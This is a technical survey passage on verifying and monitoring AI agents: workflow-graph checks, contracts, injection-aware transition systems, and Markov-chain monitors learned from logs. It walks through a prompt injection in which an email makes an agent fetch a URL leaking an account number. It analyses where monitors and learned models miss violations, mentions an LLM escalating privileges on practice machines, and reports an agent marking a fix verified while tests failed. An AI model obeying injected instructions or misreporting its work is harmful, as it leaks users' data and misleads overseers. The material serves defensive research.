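Many developers already write part of the finite model themselves. Frameworks for building agents often describe the work as a graph, in which the nodes are steps, such as a model call or a tool call, and the edges show which step may come next. *Agentproof* reads that graph from four frameworks. LangGraph states its nodes and edges outright. CrewAI gives a list of tasks and a mode, such as sequential, that implies their order. AutoGen arranges agents in a group chat, where the order of speakers determines the edges, and Google's ADK nests sequential, parallel and looping agents, which the tool has to flatten. The result is one kind of graph for all four, with a label on each node that tells, for instance, a model call from a tool call, a router or a human review. (A router is a node that chooses among several next steps.)

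The tool then runs six checks on the graph's structure:

1. The entry leads to every exit.
2. Every node that a run can reach leads to some exit, so no run gets trapped in a cycle.
3. Every node other than an exit has a next step.
4. Every edge out of a router carries the label "conditional".
5. The graph contains a human review.
6. Every tool node declares which tools it uses.

When a check fails, the checker often returns a path that shows why. In one example, a developer added a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgot to connect it to the step that sends the replies. The checker returns the path from the start through the router to the draft step, where the run stops.

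A human review anywhere in the graph satisfies the fifth check, even on a branch unrelated to the dangerous tool. A more useful, optional version checks whether every path to a listed tool passes through a human review. It deletes all the human nodes and looks for a remaining path from the entry to the listed tool. Even this version shows only that the workflow consults somebody, because the condition at the next branch determines whether the run continues after a refusal.

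*Agentproof* compiles each rule about the order of events into a finite automaton, a small machine that reads the events of a run and enters a violation state if the run breaks the rule. It then searches pairs (v, q), where v is a node of the graph and q is a state of the automaton. The search moves from (v, q) to (u, q′) for every edge from v to u, where q′ is the automaton's state after it reads the event at v. If the search never reaches a violation state, no path through the graph breaks the rule. The number of pairs is at most the number of nodes times the number of automaton states, so the search takes little compute.

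The office guarantee would need an automaton with three states, "clear", "uncleared" and "leaked". Suppose a workflow reads a confidential file and then reaches a router, which leads to the sending step either through the manager or directly. The search treats both branches as possible, so it follows both. On the direct branch the automaton goes from "uncleared" to "leaked", and the tool returns that path.

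The researchers tested the tool on 18 workflows they wrote themselves, each with 5 to 12 nodes. Five had structural defects and ten had no human review (27% and 55% in the paper). These figures don't estimate how common such faults are in practice, because the researchers planted known bad patterns in the workflows. Some of the ten did low-risk work that arguably needs no reviewer. The search over pairs found one policy violation that had not shown up in ten random runs of the same workflow, and it never visited more than 24 pairs. On artificial graphs of 5,000 nodes, the structural checks took about 105 milliseconds. That time doesn't include the search for policy violations, though nothing suggests that search would be slow for small automata.

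Checking the graph quickly is easy because it leaves out all data. Dantas and colleagues describe a related approach that treats the model as a source of arbitrary choices inside a finite state machine and checks rules about memory, tool calls and human confirmation. The evidence for this approach is thin. They tested it on 15 scenarios they created themselves, and the component that did best examined finished runs one at a time, so it could not check runs that never took place.

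### What the graph leaves out

The guarantee from *Agentproof* covers paths through the extracted graph. It extends to the agent only if that graph contains every step and transition the framework will allow. The extractors recovered every node and edge in 27 test cases built from imitations of framework objects. Nobody has yet measured how well they do on the variety of code that developers write.

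The check also depends on labelling each step correctly. For LangGraph, the checker labels a node as a human review if its name contains the word "human". It would therefore treat a review step called "manager_signoff" as a model call and raise a false alarm. Mistaking a step called "humanize_text" for a human review would be worse, because a path through it to a dangerous tool would look safe.

Some frameworks also let an agent change the graph during a run, for instance by adding another agent to the team. The proof covers only the original graph, so someone has to check the new one or forbid such changes.

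False alarms instead arise because *Agentproof* ignores the conditions on branches. Suppose the router in the office workflow goes straight to the sending step only when "tainted" is false. It then never takes that branch after a confidential reading, so the path that the tool reported is spurious. Ignoring a condition can only add paths, so the proof remains sound, but the repaired office assistant is safe because of such a condition. The tool has no refinement loop to add the condition, so a developer has to judge each alarm by hand. The paper doesn't measure how many alarms would be false.

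A sound search can also miss the behavior a policy was meant to forbid if the policy is badly stated. The policy language can express "this never happens", "after a, b must follow before a happens again", "a holds until b", "b within k steps of a" and chains of such events, and it can join rules with "and" or "or". It has no operators that look back at the past. One of the paper's example policies is meant to require approval for deployments, but it says that an approval must follow a deployment. By the paper's definition, the automaton for this form reports a violation only when a second deployment happens with no approval since the first. An agent that deploys once without approval and then stops has not violated the policy. All 15 test policies fit the language, but the people who wrote them had also designed the language.

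### Assuming that each step does its job

A workflow proof can establish more if it assumes more about the model. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives each step of a workflow a contract, with a precondition that must hold before the step and a postcondition that should hold after it. The proof language Lean then checks that earlier steps supply what later ones need. In one example, a step that writes an answer requires a list of "passages" and a "summary", but the step before it produces "snippets" and no summary, so the check fails before anyone runs the workflow.

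The proof assumes that a model step whose precondition holds can achieve its postcondition. In Lean, this assumption is an axiom that guarantees only that some resulting state satisfies the postcondition, not that every reply leads to such a state. The axiom alone can therefore show at most that a good run is possible, but a safety proof has to cover every run. As printed, the axiom also applies to steps whose postconditions no state can satisfy, which produces a contradiction from which Lean can prove anything. Requiring each postcondition to be satisfiable would fix this second problem. The first is harder to fix because an axiom covering every reply would be false of any real model.

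The method does well at finding badly built workflows. Wang and colleagues had a language model generate candidate workflows and write their contracts, then compared three workflows that passed the check with three that failed. On 50 hard programming tasks, five models solved an average of 58.3% with the passing workflows and 43.5% with the failing ones. They also used the check to guide repairs to one failing workflow, and one model's success rate rose from 52% to 62%. A manual review found errors in 36 of the 1,460 conditions the model had written, but correcting them changed none of the check's results.

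But a workflow that passes the check can still go wrong when a step breaks its contract. In one programming task, the verification step treated a fix as verified while tests were still failing. Wang and colleagues handle such cases after the run by checking its record against the contracts, using another language model to judge conditions that have no formal definition. For the office assistant, an equivalent assumption would be that the model never asks to send an uncleared file, but a planted instruction is meant to make it ask.

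### An injected instruction as an extra step

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, includes the model's possible disobedience in the transition system itself. Each agent follows a plan, a fixed list of commands that a trusted planner writes from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. A program counter marks the current command. The model can depart from the plan only after the agent has read untrusted content, by treating part of that content as an instruction and issuing a tool call that the plan doesn't contain.

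Two rules define the agent's steps. If the model isn't following an injected instruction, the agent carries out the plan's next command and advances the counter. If it is, the agent issues the injected call and leaves the counter unchanged, so the planned command happens later. The injected call can use anything in the agent's memory for its arguments, including secrets. A monitor allows or refuses each call, whether planned or injected.

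Take an agent that summarises an email for a user called Alice. Its plan has three commands:

- At counter 0, it looks up Alice's account number.
- At counter 1, it reads the email, which contains an instruction to fetch a web address with the account number in it.
- At counter 2, the plan says to write the summary. The model obeys the email instead, the agent fetches the address, and the attacker has the number. The counter is still at 2, and the agent goes on to write the summary as if nothing had happened.

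In a graph of the plan, an injected call is a loop from a position back to itself. From the first read of untrusted data onwards, every position gains one such loop for each tool that an injection can call. The plan itself is intact, so a checker that looked only at the plan would find nothing wrong.

Dongol's remedy is a "fence", which permanently withdraws those tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. The monitor then refuses every injected call. Dongol proves that any plan behind such a fence is "relatively secure", meaning that the agent would also have each of the plan's leaks if its model ignored untrusted content. The comparison is needed because some disclosures are intended, as when an assistant sends the user's free hours to anyone who asks for a meeting. Relative security involves pairs of runs, so it is not a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, but the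 extra steps would be the same in a model built to check a safety property.

A fence, where the agent gives up the tool for sending, leaves no gap only if it takes effect by the first untrusted reading. If the agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then gives up the tool, an injected call can send the secret before the fence takes effect. If the agent gives up the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, the model can still send whatever was in memory at the start. Dongol worked out such verdicts for 25 small agents, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked the whole theory in about 31,600 lines.

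The fence theorem doesn't quite cover every possible model. It assumes that each injection is a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so it excludes a model that waits to see whether the monitor refuses a call. It also requires every call to pass through the monitor. Finally, it excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no plan to compare the calls with.

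### One loop with every tool

Those are among the most common agents. Their harness is a single loop that shows the model the conversation and the full list of tools, runs whatever the model requests, and starts again. With k tools, n calls can use the tools in kⁿ different sequences, and the harness permits all of them.

Suppose the office harness had no rule for sending mail, and the manager agreed to everything. Over ten calls, the four tools allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences. To count the ones that respect the guarantee, let cₙ be the number of safe sequences of n calls after which no confidential reading is waiting for approval, and uₙ the number after which one is. Then

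cₙ₊₁ = 3cₙ + uₙ

uₙ₊₁ = cₙ + 2uₙ

If nothing is waiting, a confidential reading changes that, and the other three calls do not. If something is waiting, reading either kind of file changes nothing, an approval clears it, and sending mail violates the guarantee. Starting from c₀ = 1 and u₀ = 0, ten rounds give 278,125 safe sequences that end with nothing waiting and 171,875 that end with something waiting, for a total of 450,000. The other 598,576 sequences, or 57%, leak.

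A checker needs only one bad sequence to show that the rule can be broken, and the shortest has two calls: read a confidential file, then send mail. Every sequence of calls is possible in this loop, so any rule about their order fails if it forbids even one sequence. Refinement can't help, because the harness really would carry out the calls if the model chose them.

The most serious objection to this approach is that the checker gives the same verdict for a careful model and a reckless one, and the developer could have predicted that verdict without it. The verdict is correct, since nothing in the harness prevents the leak. The objection also applies to agents that follow a plan. If an injection can call every tool and there is no fence, the extra steps allow any sequence of calls between planned commands once the agent has read untrusted data.

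### Narrowing the harness

The defenders reply that the developer should change the harness until it permits less. How much flexibility the agent loses depends on the change. The repaired rule for sending, which blocks mail while a confidential reading is waiting, removes exactly the 598,576 leaking sequences and keeps all 450,000 safe ones. A fixed workflow that reads a confidential file, asks the manager and sends the mail, once each, is just as safe but allows only one sequence. The graph makes the fixed workflow easier to verify, and for a routine task that may be all the company wants.

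A compromise is to let the model write the plan and then require it to follow that plan. *Soteria* (2026) checks each plan before running it. The verifier follows the plan's branches and tracks what must be true at each point, adding each branch's condition and each tool call's guaranteed result. It accepts the plan only if every call meets the tool's precondition, the plan can't get stuck halfway, and every possible trace satisfies the policies. The model can therefore design a new workflow for each task, but it can't change the workflow once the task has begun. The plan needs a branch for every result that a tool's contract allows, including unexpected ones.

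Rules that restrict an agent's choices too much can stop it altogether. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written company policies into conditions on tool calls, and checks the candidate rules for structural faults before using them. One policy required a retail assistant to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two user-lookup tools needed for authentication. An agent under that rule would have been safe but unable to help any customer. The check repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline's policies and 7 of 53 for the retail policies.

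Dongol's fence can also stop an agent from doing its work. The agent that summarises emails loses nothing when the fence removes its web access, because its plan never uses the web. But an agent that has to answer the email needs the sending tool after it has read the message, which is when the fence withdraws it. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the agent used for comparison works behind the same fence. Even a monitor that refuses every call is relatively secure, so somebody has to test separately whether the agent can still do its work.

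Koohestani and colleagues recommend choosing the weakest kind of memory that the task allows. A few slots are enough for booking a flight, but open-ended research needs notes that can grow and that the agent can reread in any order.

Narrowing the model's choices by tool name helps least when the agent has a command line. The harness treats the command line as one tool, but a single call to it can read a confidential file and send it out. The developer then has to limit what commands can reach, for instance by cutting off the network. That would keep the file inside the company, but the agent could no longer install a library or look anything up online.

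## Learning a finite model from recorded runs

A harness with a single loop permits every sequence of tool calls, but agents produce only a small fraction of them. A coding agent, for example, typically searches for the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and starts again. The second approach to abstraction relies on such patterns. It fits a small finite model to recorded runs and uses it to estimate how likely a bad event is. This estimate can be lower for a safer language model, whereas a worst-case check gives the same result for every language model in the same harness.

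In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) measured how regular agents' behavior is. They replaced each message in a log with a label for its kind of activity, such as "search" or "edit", and calculated the uncertainty of the next label in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For the coding agent SWE-agent, the uncertainty was 2.16 bits without context, like an even choice among four or five activities. Given the previous activity, it fell to 1.06 bits, like an even choice between two. Whole runs rarely repeat (SWE-agent's 2,000 runs followed 1,730 different paths), but the paths consist of the same few short steps in different orders.

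A small model of these steps can hold useful knowledge. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 runs of a large language model trying to gain administrator rights on each of 12 practice computers with deliberate security holes. They fitted a Markov chain to the runs on each computer and used the chains to suggest one step at a time to a much smaller language model. The smaller model succeeded in 1 of 60 attempts on its own and in 23 of 60 with the suggestions. The suggestions also drew on stored examples of commands, so the improvement isn't due to the chains alone.

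### How ProbGuard builds and uses a chain

Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, turn a learned chain into a monitor. One of their examples is a household robot that must not stay out of the kitchen too long while the stove is on. The method has six steps:

1. An expert defines the unsafe condition and the predicates it depends on. Here they are "is the stove on?", "is the robot in the kitchen?" and "has it been away too long?"
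2. A program answers these questions at every moment of every recorded run and writes the answers as a string of ones and zeros, a bit vector. Three predicates give at most eight vectors, and 101 is the unsafe one. The expert also rules out vectors and steps that cannot occur.
3. The program counts how often each vector follows each other vector. In the example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of those cases (16.85%) the stove was on at the next step.
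4. The program adds 1 to the count of every step the expert considers possible, including steps that no run took. This is called smoothing.
5. A model checker computes, for each vector, the probability that the robot never reaches the unsafe one.
6. While the agent runs, the monitor looks up this probability for the current vector and intervenes if it is below a threshold θ.

With smoothing, the estimated probability of a step from i to j is

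P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded steps from i to j, nᵢ is the number of all recorded steps from i, and kᵢ is the number of steps from i that the expert considers possible.

The office assistant shows what smoothing contributes. Suppose its harness has no rule for sending mail, and 30 recorded runs contain no leak. These are invented counts for the 30 runs, where "clear" means that no confidential reading is waiting for approval:

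| Current state | Next: clear | Next: uncleared | Next: run ends | Next: leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 40 | 20 | 30 | Impossible |
| Uncleared | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The raw frequencies give a leak a probability of zero. Smoothing gives a step from "uncleared" to "leaked" a probability of (0 + 1) / (30 + 4), or about 3%. Let c and u be the probabilities that a run eventually leaks from the clear and uncleared states. Then

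c = (41c + 21u) / 93

u = (21c + 11u + 1) / 34

and the solution is c = 2.8% and u = 6.9%. The probability of staying safe is therefore 97.2% at the start of a run and 93.1% after a confidential reading. A monitor with θ = 0.95 would intervene after every confidential reading, and one with θ = 0.9 would never intervene.

Since no run leaked, the 2.8% comes entirely from the ones that smoothing adds to the counts. With ten times as many runs in the same proportions, it would fall to 0.3%. Smoothing is still better than a probability of zero, because it keeps a possible step in the model. But it helps only with steps that the expert has thought of, and only if the model contains the unsafe state. Wang and Wei's printed algorithm takes its states from the recorded runs, while their text uses every combination of answers as a state. If the 30 clean office runs supplied the states, the chain would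 have no "leaked" state and the monitor would never intervene.

### Results in simulated homes and cars

For the household tests, Wang and Wei used an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older language model, and fitted a chain to 30 runs of each task. When the probability of staying safe fell below the threshold, the monitor either halted the run or added a warning about the predicted danger to the model's next prompt.

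| Monitor's response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompt below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The first column means little without the second, because a monitor that halts every run immediately has no unsafe runs. A fairer comparison is a monitor that stops about two thirds of the runs at random before they begin. It would also leave about 20% of the tasks complete, but about 14% of the runs would still be unsafe. With the learned chain, only 5.20% were unsafe, so the chain carries information about which runs are likely to become unsafe. At the strictest threshold, though, the agent lost more than four fifths of its completed tasks.

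Re-prompting did better than halting below 0.5 on both measures, but it gives no guarantee because the monitor only adds text to the prompt. The model may still output the unsafe action despite the warning, and the harness will then carry it out.

The same method monitored Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. In seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, the monitor always raised an alarm beforehand. On safe drives, its false-alarm rate was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at 0.7, where alarms did not distinguish unsafe drives from safe ones. At 0.3, warnings ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds.

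Thresholds therefore don't carry over from one use to another, even though they are all probabilities. The household monitor performed best at 0.7 and 0.9, but the driving monitor was already useless at 0.7. Whoever deploys such a monitor has to set its threshold using safe runs of the same system.

### When the kind of task predicts the violation

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tested an agent much like the office assistant. They ran Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated workplace tasks, many of which involved reading sensitive files and sending messages. Their abstract state records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated".

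They fitted a separate chain to each of four kinds of task. In communication tasks, an agent at the second level, "mild", had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% from any level. On 72 held-out runs, a monitor using these chains caught 94.7% of the violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs. It gave its warning an average of 3.7 steps before the violation.

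Their counts suggest that most of the predictive power comes from the kind of task. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the other 157 did. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run from the start, without any chain, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). The chains did no better by these measures, though their monitor intervened only after the risk rose.

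The violation rate may also be too high. Dhodapkar and Pishori point out that their classifier doesn't inspect email contents, so it counts an email sent after the agent has read something sensitive as a violation, even if the agent removed everything sensitive from the email.

They also report that every agent eventually commits a violation if nobody supervises it. This follows from the design of the chain. The risk level never goes down, every level has some chance of leading to a violation, and there is no state for a finished run, so the chain keeps going until a violation occurs. The office chain would give the same result if its "run ends" column were removed.

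### What thirty runs can establish

Thirty runs are too few to rule out rare failures. If each run fails with probability p, then 30 independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%. So 30 clean runs exclude, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 9.5%. Excluding rates above 1% takes 299 clean runs, and excluding rates above 0.1% takes 2,995. This calculation needs no abstraction, only independent runs on the same mix of tasks that the agent will meet later.

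A chain can extract more information from the same runs because it combines steps from different runs. Suppose a leak needs two steps in a row, each with a probability of 10%. Only one run in a hundred contains both, but many contain one of them, so the chain estimates each probability separately and multiplies the two. The product is correct only if the current abstract state alone determines the probability of the second step.

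Wang and Wei calculated how many runs their chains would need for the estimated probability of staying safe to be within 0.1 of the true value, with 95% confidence. The household chains, with smoothing, would need between 530 and 100,000 runs, and the driving chains, without smoothing, between 185 and 1,016. They used 30 in both cases, and they say they were testing whether the monitor is useful, not certifying the chains.

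The requirements vary so much because small errors add up over a long run. If the true chance of a violation is 0.001 at each step and the chain puts it at zero, then over 1,000 steps the true chance is 63% and the chain still gives zero. The "conditioning number" measures how far errors in single steps can grow, and the number of runs needed rises with its square. The conditioning number was at most 481 for the household chains. For the driving chains it was between 10 million and 100 million, because the car stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of steps.

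The driving figures leave out smoothing because it would require an impractical number of runs. But without smoothing, the chain assigns probability zero to every step that no run took, which is the problem smoothing was meant to solve.

Even a chain that met the bound would be unreliable for estimating rare harms. If it gave a 99% probability of staying safe, the true probability could be 89%. The bound also assumes that the abstract states form a Markov chain, and Wang and Wei note that it doesn't cover a badly chosen abstraction.

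Sparse data is a common problem in this work. One of the chains in *ATLAS* has 57 states and comes from 20 runs of at most 20 turns each, so there are at most about seven recorded steps per state. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use the chains to explain and transfer strategies, and leave formal verification to future work.

Testing a fitted chain on runs that weren't used to fit it is a sensible precaution. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, fit a chain to half of the runs and check whether it predicts how soon the other half succeed. They also test whether the step before last affects what happens next, which it shouldn't in a Markov chain. On seven controlled sets of runs, the predicted probability of success by a given step was off by at most 5.3 percentage points, and all seven chains passed the test of fit. They have not yet tried the method on raw logs from the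 benchmarks SWE-bench and τ-bench. Such a test can expose a bad chain, but it compares common outcomes, so a chain that passes can still lack a rare, harmful step.

### Merging runs by their last activity

Wang and Wei rely on an expert to choose the predicates. Cho and colleagues need only a rule that labels each message with an activity, such as the name of the tool it calls. They then build a finite state machine in three steps:

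1. Arrange all the runs in a tree, in which two runs share a branch for as long as their labels agree.
2. Merge all the points in the tree that the same activity leads to.
3. Delete any step that occurs only once in the logs, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The resulting machine has one state for each activity plus a starting state. In effect, it lists which activities can come directly after each activity. On twelve public datasets with 6 to 42 activities, the machines had 7 to 43 states. Even for SWE-agent, whose runs average 87 steps, the method took about a tenth of a second.

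Merging adds runs that nobody recorded. Suppose the office logs contain three runs:

- Read a confidential file, get approval, send mail.
- Read a confidential file, read an ordinary file, get approval, send mail.
- Read an ordinary file, send mail.

None of the three recorded runs leaks. After merging, the machine has a single state for "read an ordinary file", and either approval or mail can follow it. The machine therefore allows a fourth run that does leak, in which the assistant reads a confidential file, then an ordinary file, and then sends mail.

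The merged machine over-approximates the recorded runs. Like any sound abstraction, it keeps a path for each run, and its extra paths join the beginning of one run to the end of another. If the harness has no rule for sending mail, the fourth run is a real danger missing from the logs, but in the repaired harness it is a spurious counterexample.

The extra paths also let the machine follow new runs. Cho and colleagues replay each new run until it takes a step that the machine lacks, and record the share of the run completed by then. This share averaged at least 99.7% on every dataset. The machines also rejected at least 99.9% of runs whose steps had been shuffled, so they do not accept just any sequence of steps. They were worse at detecting a missing step, which is how a skipped approval would appear in a run. When the researchers deleted one activity from real customer-service runs, the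 machines still accepted between 20% and 39% of the results.

### Predicting failure, and changing the language model

The machines' main use so far is to predict which runs will fail. A standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. Cho and colleagues got between 0.703 and 0.941 on nine datasets, with the best result on customer service for a telephone company. In most of these datasets, "failure" means that the agent didn't finish its task. On ATBench, the only one with safety labels, they got 0.894.

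The prediction comes from a trained classifier that uses statistics for each state of the machine, such as message length and how often errors occur. Whether a run fits the machine predicts almost nothing by itself, with an AUROC of about 0.5. On SWE-agent, a simpler classifier scored 0.813 with these statistics and 0.793 with features of the activity sequence, which can be computed without the machine.

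The researchers also tried a simple monitor that watches for repetitive behaviour. On SWE-agent, it caught 95.5% of failing runs, on average about a third of the way through, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. But 84.3% of all SWE-agent runs failed, so a monitor that flagged every run would have been correct almost as often.

Cho and colleagues compared their method with their own implementation of ProbGuard on five datasets. Their method had an average AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.641 for ProbGuard. ProbGuard was at a disadvantage because these datasets have no expert predicates, so the researchers used the latest activity as its abstract state. Their own machine also has one state per activity, so the gap must come from what each method computes on those states. ProbGuard used a single probability of reaching a state associated with failure, while the other method gave a trained classifier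 many statistics, including message lengths. The result is weak evidence of how ProbGuard would perform with good predicates.

The results of switching between language models are more encouraging. In the customer-service data, four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of them old by now) did the same tasks with the same tools. One machine, built from the runs of all four, could replay each model's runs in full. A machine built from one model's runs could replay, on average, 96% to 99% of a run by another model. Failure prediction worsened more, with mean AUROC falling from 0.877 within one model to 0.786 across models.

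It seems, then, that the tools and tasks largely determine which activities can follow each other, and that the language model affects how often they do. A company that upgrades its language model might be able to keep most of the old machine's structure, but it would need new runs to estimate the probabilities.

Learned machines can also reveal violations that a benchmark misses. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained one on customer-service runs and checked it against five rules about how a retail agent should use its tools. Of the 265 recorded runs that the benchmark had marked as successful, 21 broke a rule, and the researchers confirmed the violations in the original logs.

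### Steps that the logs lack

A learned machine can support a claim about future runs only if it contains every step that those runs might take. Cho and colleagues work out how many runs this requires. Suppose there are r possible steps, and each appears in a run with probability at least p. The probability that N independent runs all miss a particular step is at most (1 − p)ᴺ, which is no more than e^(−pN). The probability that they miss at least one of the r steps is then at most r·e^(−pN). To keep this below δ, we need

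N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ)

For SWE-agent, r is 51. If every step appears in at least 1% of runs, and we accept a 5% chance of missing one, the formula gives 100 × ln(1,020), or 693 runs. The researchers had 1,600 runs for building the machine. If a step may appear in as few as 0.01% of runs, the number needed rises to about 69,300.

The weak point is p, which the analyst has to assume because no one can tell from the logs how rare the missing steps are. The number of steps, r, matters much less because the required number of runs grows only with its logarithm. Doubling r to 102 would add only 69 runs to the 693.

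The filter in the last step of the construction makes the problem worse. Suppose the assistant reads a confidential file and immediately sends mail in one of 2,000 office runs. The filter deletes this leaking step because it occurred only once and its state has another way out, the approval that usually follows a confidential reading. The machine is then no longer sound even for the runs that produced it. Removing one-off digressions makes sense for predicting ordinary behaviour, but a dangerous step may well occur only once in the recorded runs.

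The filter also weakens the coverage bound, because a step now has to occur at least twice to stay in the machine. If we require each of the 51 steps to appear in two separate runs, the number of runs needed rises from 693 to about 920. The average replay score would not reveal the loss of a step. If one run in a hundred ends with a step that the machine lacks, and runs have 87 steps, the average is still 99.99%.

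Huang and colleagues construct a more cautious machine. When an event occurs that has never followed the current state in the logs, the machine moves to a separate state that it can't leave. They use the machine for diagnosis, but a safety check could treat that state as bad, so that no unseen step would count as safe. The check would then also raise an alarm whenever the agent does something harmless for the first time.

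All these sample sizes are calculated assuming that future runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. An attacker who plants an instruction in a file changes that distribution, and a step that never occurred in 69,300 ordinary runs may then occur in the next one.

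## Refining a learned model with AgentGuard and TriCEGAR

The learned models described so far keep the abstract states that an expert or a labelling rule chose before learning began. If one of those states merges situations that should be separate, collecting more runs won't separate them. Counterexample-guided refinement would, in principle, find the state to split. The most direct attempt to apply it to agents consists of two papers, AgentGuard, which supplies the learned model, and TriCEGAR, which supplies the refinement.

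### A model that grows while the agent works

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) adds a layer that observes an existing agent's tool calls and learns a Markov decision process while the agent runs. The developer lists the abstract states, the actions and the questions to ask in a configuration file, and adds a call to the harness to report each transition between states. A background process counts these transitions, updates the model's probabilities and periodically passes the model to Storm, a program that computes probabilities for such models. If a result crosses a threshold, AgentGuard can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

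The worked example is RepairAgent, which fixes bugs with 14 tools. Its program already divides the work into phases, such as "understand the bug", "collect information" and "try to fix the bug", so they can serve as the abstract states. In Koohestani's illustration, once the agent has formed a hypothesis, it searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls the other 25%.

Most agents don't have such a list of phases. Koohestani names the hand-written states as a limitation, and someone has to revise them whenever the agent's tools or memory change. *TriCEGAR*, published by Koohestani and colleagues in January 2026, is meant to build the states automatically.

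### Choosing predicates by the next tool call

At each tool call, the monitor takes a snapshot of the agent, recording the tool, its arguments and result, and a selection of variables: the goal (such as the bug report), flags for progress (such as "tests passed") and running statistics (such as the number of steps or the size of the code changes). Each variable's type determines which yes-or-no checks the program can run on it. The program can check whether a number exceeds a threshold, whether a flag is true, or whether a list is empty. Checks on the meaning of a text are planned, but the prototype lacks them.

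The program arranges these questions in a predicate tree. Every snapshot starts at the root and follows the branches that match its answers until it reaches a leaf, and each leaf is one abstract state. To decide which question to ask at a branch, the program compares how much each one reduces the uncertainty about the agent's next tool call. This reduction is the information gain:

IG(B, π) = H(B) − (|B₁| / |B|) H(B₁) − (|B₀| / |B|) H(B₀)

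Here B is the set of snapshots at the branch, π is the question, and B₁ and B₀ are the snapshots where the answer is yes and no, respectively. H is the uncertainty of the next tool call, in bits.

Take eight snapshots of a coding agent. After four of them the agent commits its code (saves it to the project's shared history), and after the other four it goes on editing. The uncertainty is 1 bit. Two questions are available:

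| Question | Yes | No | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the tests passed? | 4 commits | 4 edits | 1 − 0 = 1 bit |
| Has the agent taken more than ten steps? | 3 commits, 1 edit | 1 commit, 3 edits | 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits |

The tree splits on the test result, and neither half needs another question. On real logs, the program keeps splitting until no question's gain exceeds a minimum that the developer sets.

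The next tool call is a convenient target because the log always contains it, so nobody has to label runs as safe or unsafe. But it can be the wrong target for safety. Suppose an office assistant sends mail just as often when a confidential reading is waiting for approval as when none is. Splitting on whether a confidential reading is waiting then gains 0 bits, so the tree leaves that predicate out, even though it matters for this assistant's safety. Clarke and colleagues' original loop would choose the predicate because it separates states in which the violation can happen from states in which it can't. The developer also has to pick which variables go into the snapshot, and the tree cannot split on a fact that nobody recorded.

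Once the tree exists, the program counts how often each tool call led from one leaf to another. The probability of arriving in s′ after using tool a in state s is

P(s, a, s′) = C(s, a, s′) / C(s, a)

where C stands for the counts. Unlike ProbGuard, TriCEGAR uses no smoothing, so a step that no run took is absent from the model. It also stores the recorded runs in a trie, the kind of branching tree from which Cho and colleagues build their machines. The trie makes it quick to look up whether any run began with a given sequence of steps.

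### What "spurious" means here

The classical loop uses the program's code to determine whether the concrete system can follow a counterexample. TriCEGAR has no code for the language model, so it looks the path up in the trie of recorded runs instead. If a run matches, the counterexample is real. If none does, TriCEGAR treats the counterexample as spurious and splits a state to remove it, although the system may still be able to follow a path that is missing from the log.

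Each step of such a path is in the log, because the model contains only logged steps. The lookup can therefore reject a path only if the path joins the beginning of one run to the end of another. Some of these joined paths are impossible and others are merely rare, but the trie doesn't show which are which.

Koohestani and colleagues describe their notion of spuriousness as based on evidence and useful for deciding where to refine, and they warn that "the abstraction may miss unobserved concrete behaviors". If a property holds on the model, it holds for all the observed traces, but a developer could establish that by searching the log for violations, without building a model.

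### A commit after failed tests

Suppose a coding agent commits its code after failed tests in 1 run out of 500, and the harness has no rule against it. The probability that 300 independent runs all miss the event is

(1 − 1/500)³⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

So the log is more likely than not to lack it. A 95% chance of recording it at least once takes 1,497 runs.

TriCEGAR's procedure could then go as in this example, whose counts are invented. The first tree came from early runs in which the agent reviewed its changes only after the tests had passed. The tree therefore has a single state, "changes reviewed", which doesn't record the test result. Later, the agent sometimes reviews its changes after failed tests too. By the 300th run, the log contains 300 reviews after passed tests, each followed by a commit, and 20 reviews after failed tests, each followed by more editing.

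1. The model now contains the path "tests failed", "changes reviewed", "committed". The first step comes from the 20 reviews after a failure and the second from the 300 after a success.
2. Storm computes the highest probability of a commit after failed tests. Starting from "tests failed", it is 100%, because nothing in the model stops the agent from taking those two steps.
3. The program looks for the path in the trie, finds no run that took it, and judges it spurious.
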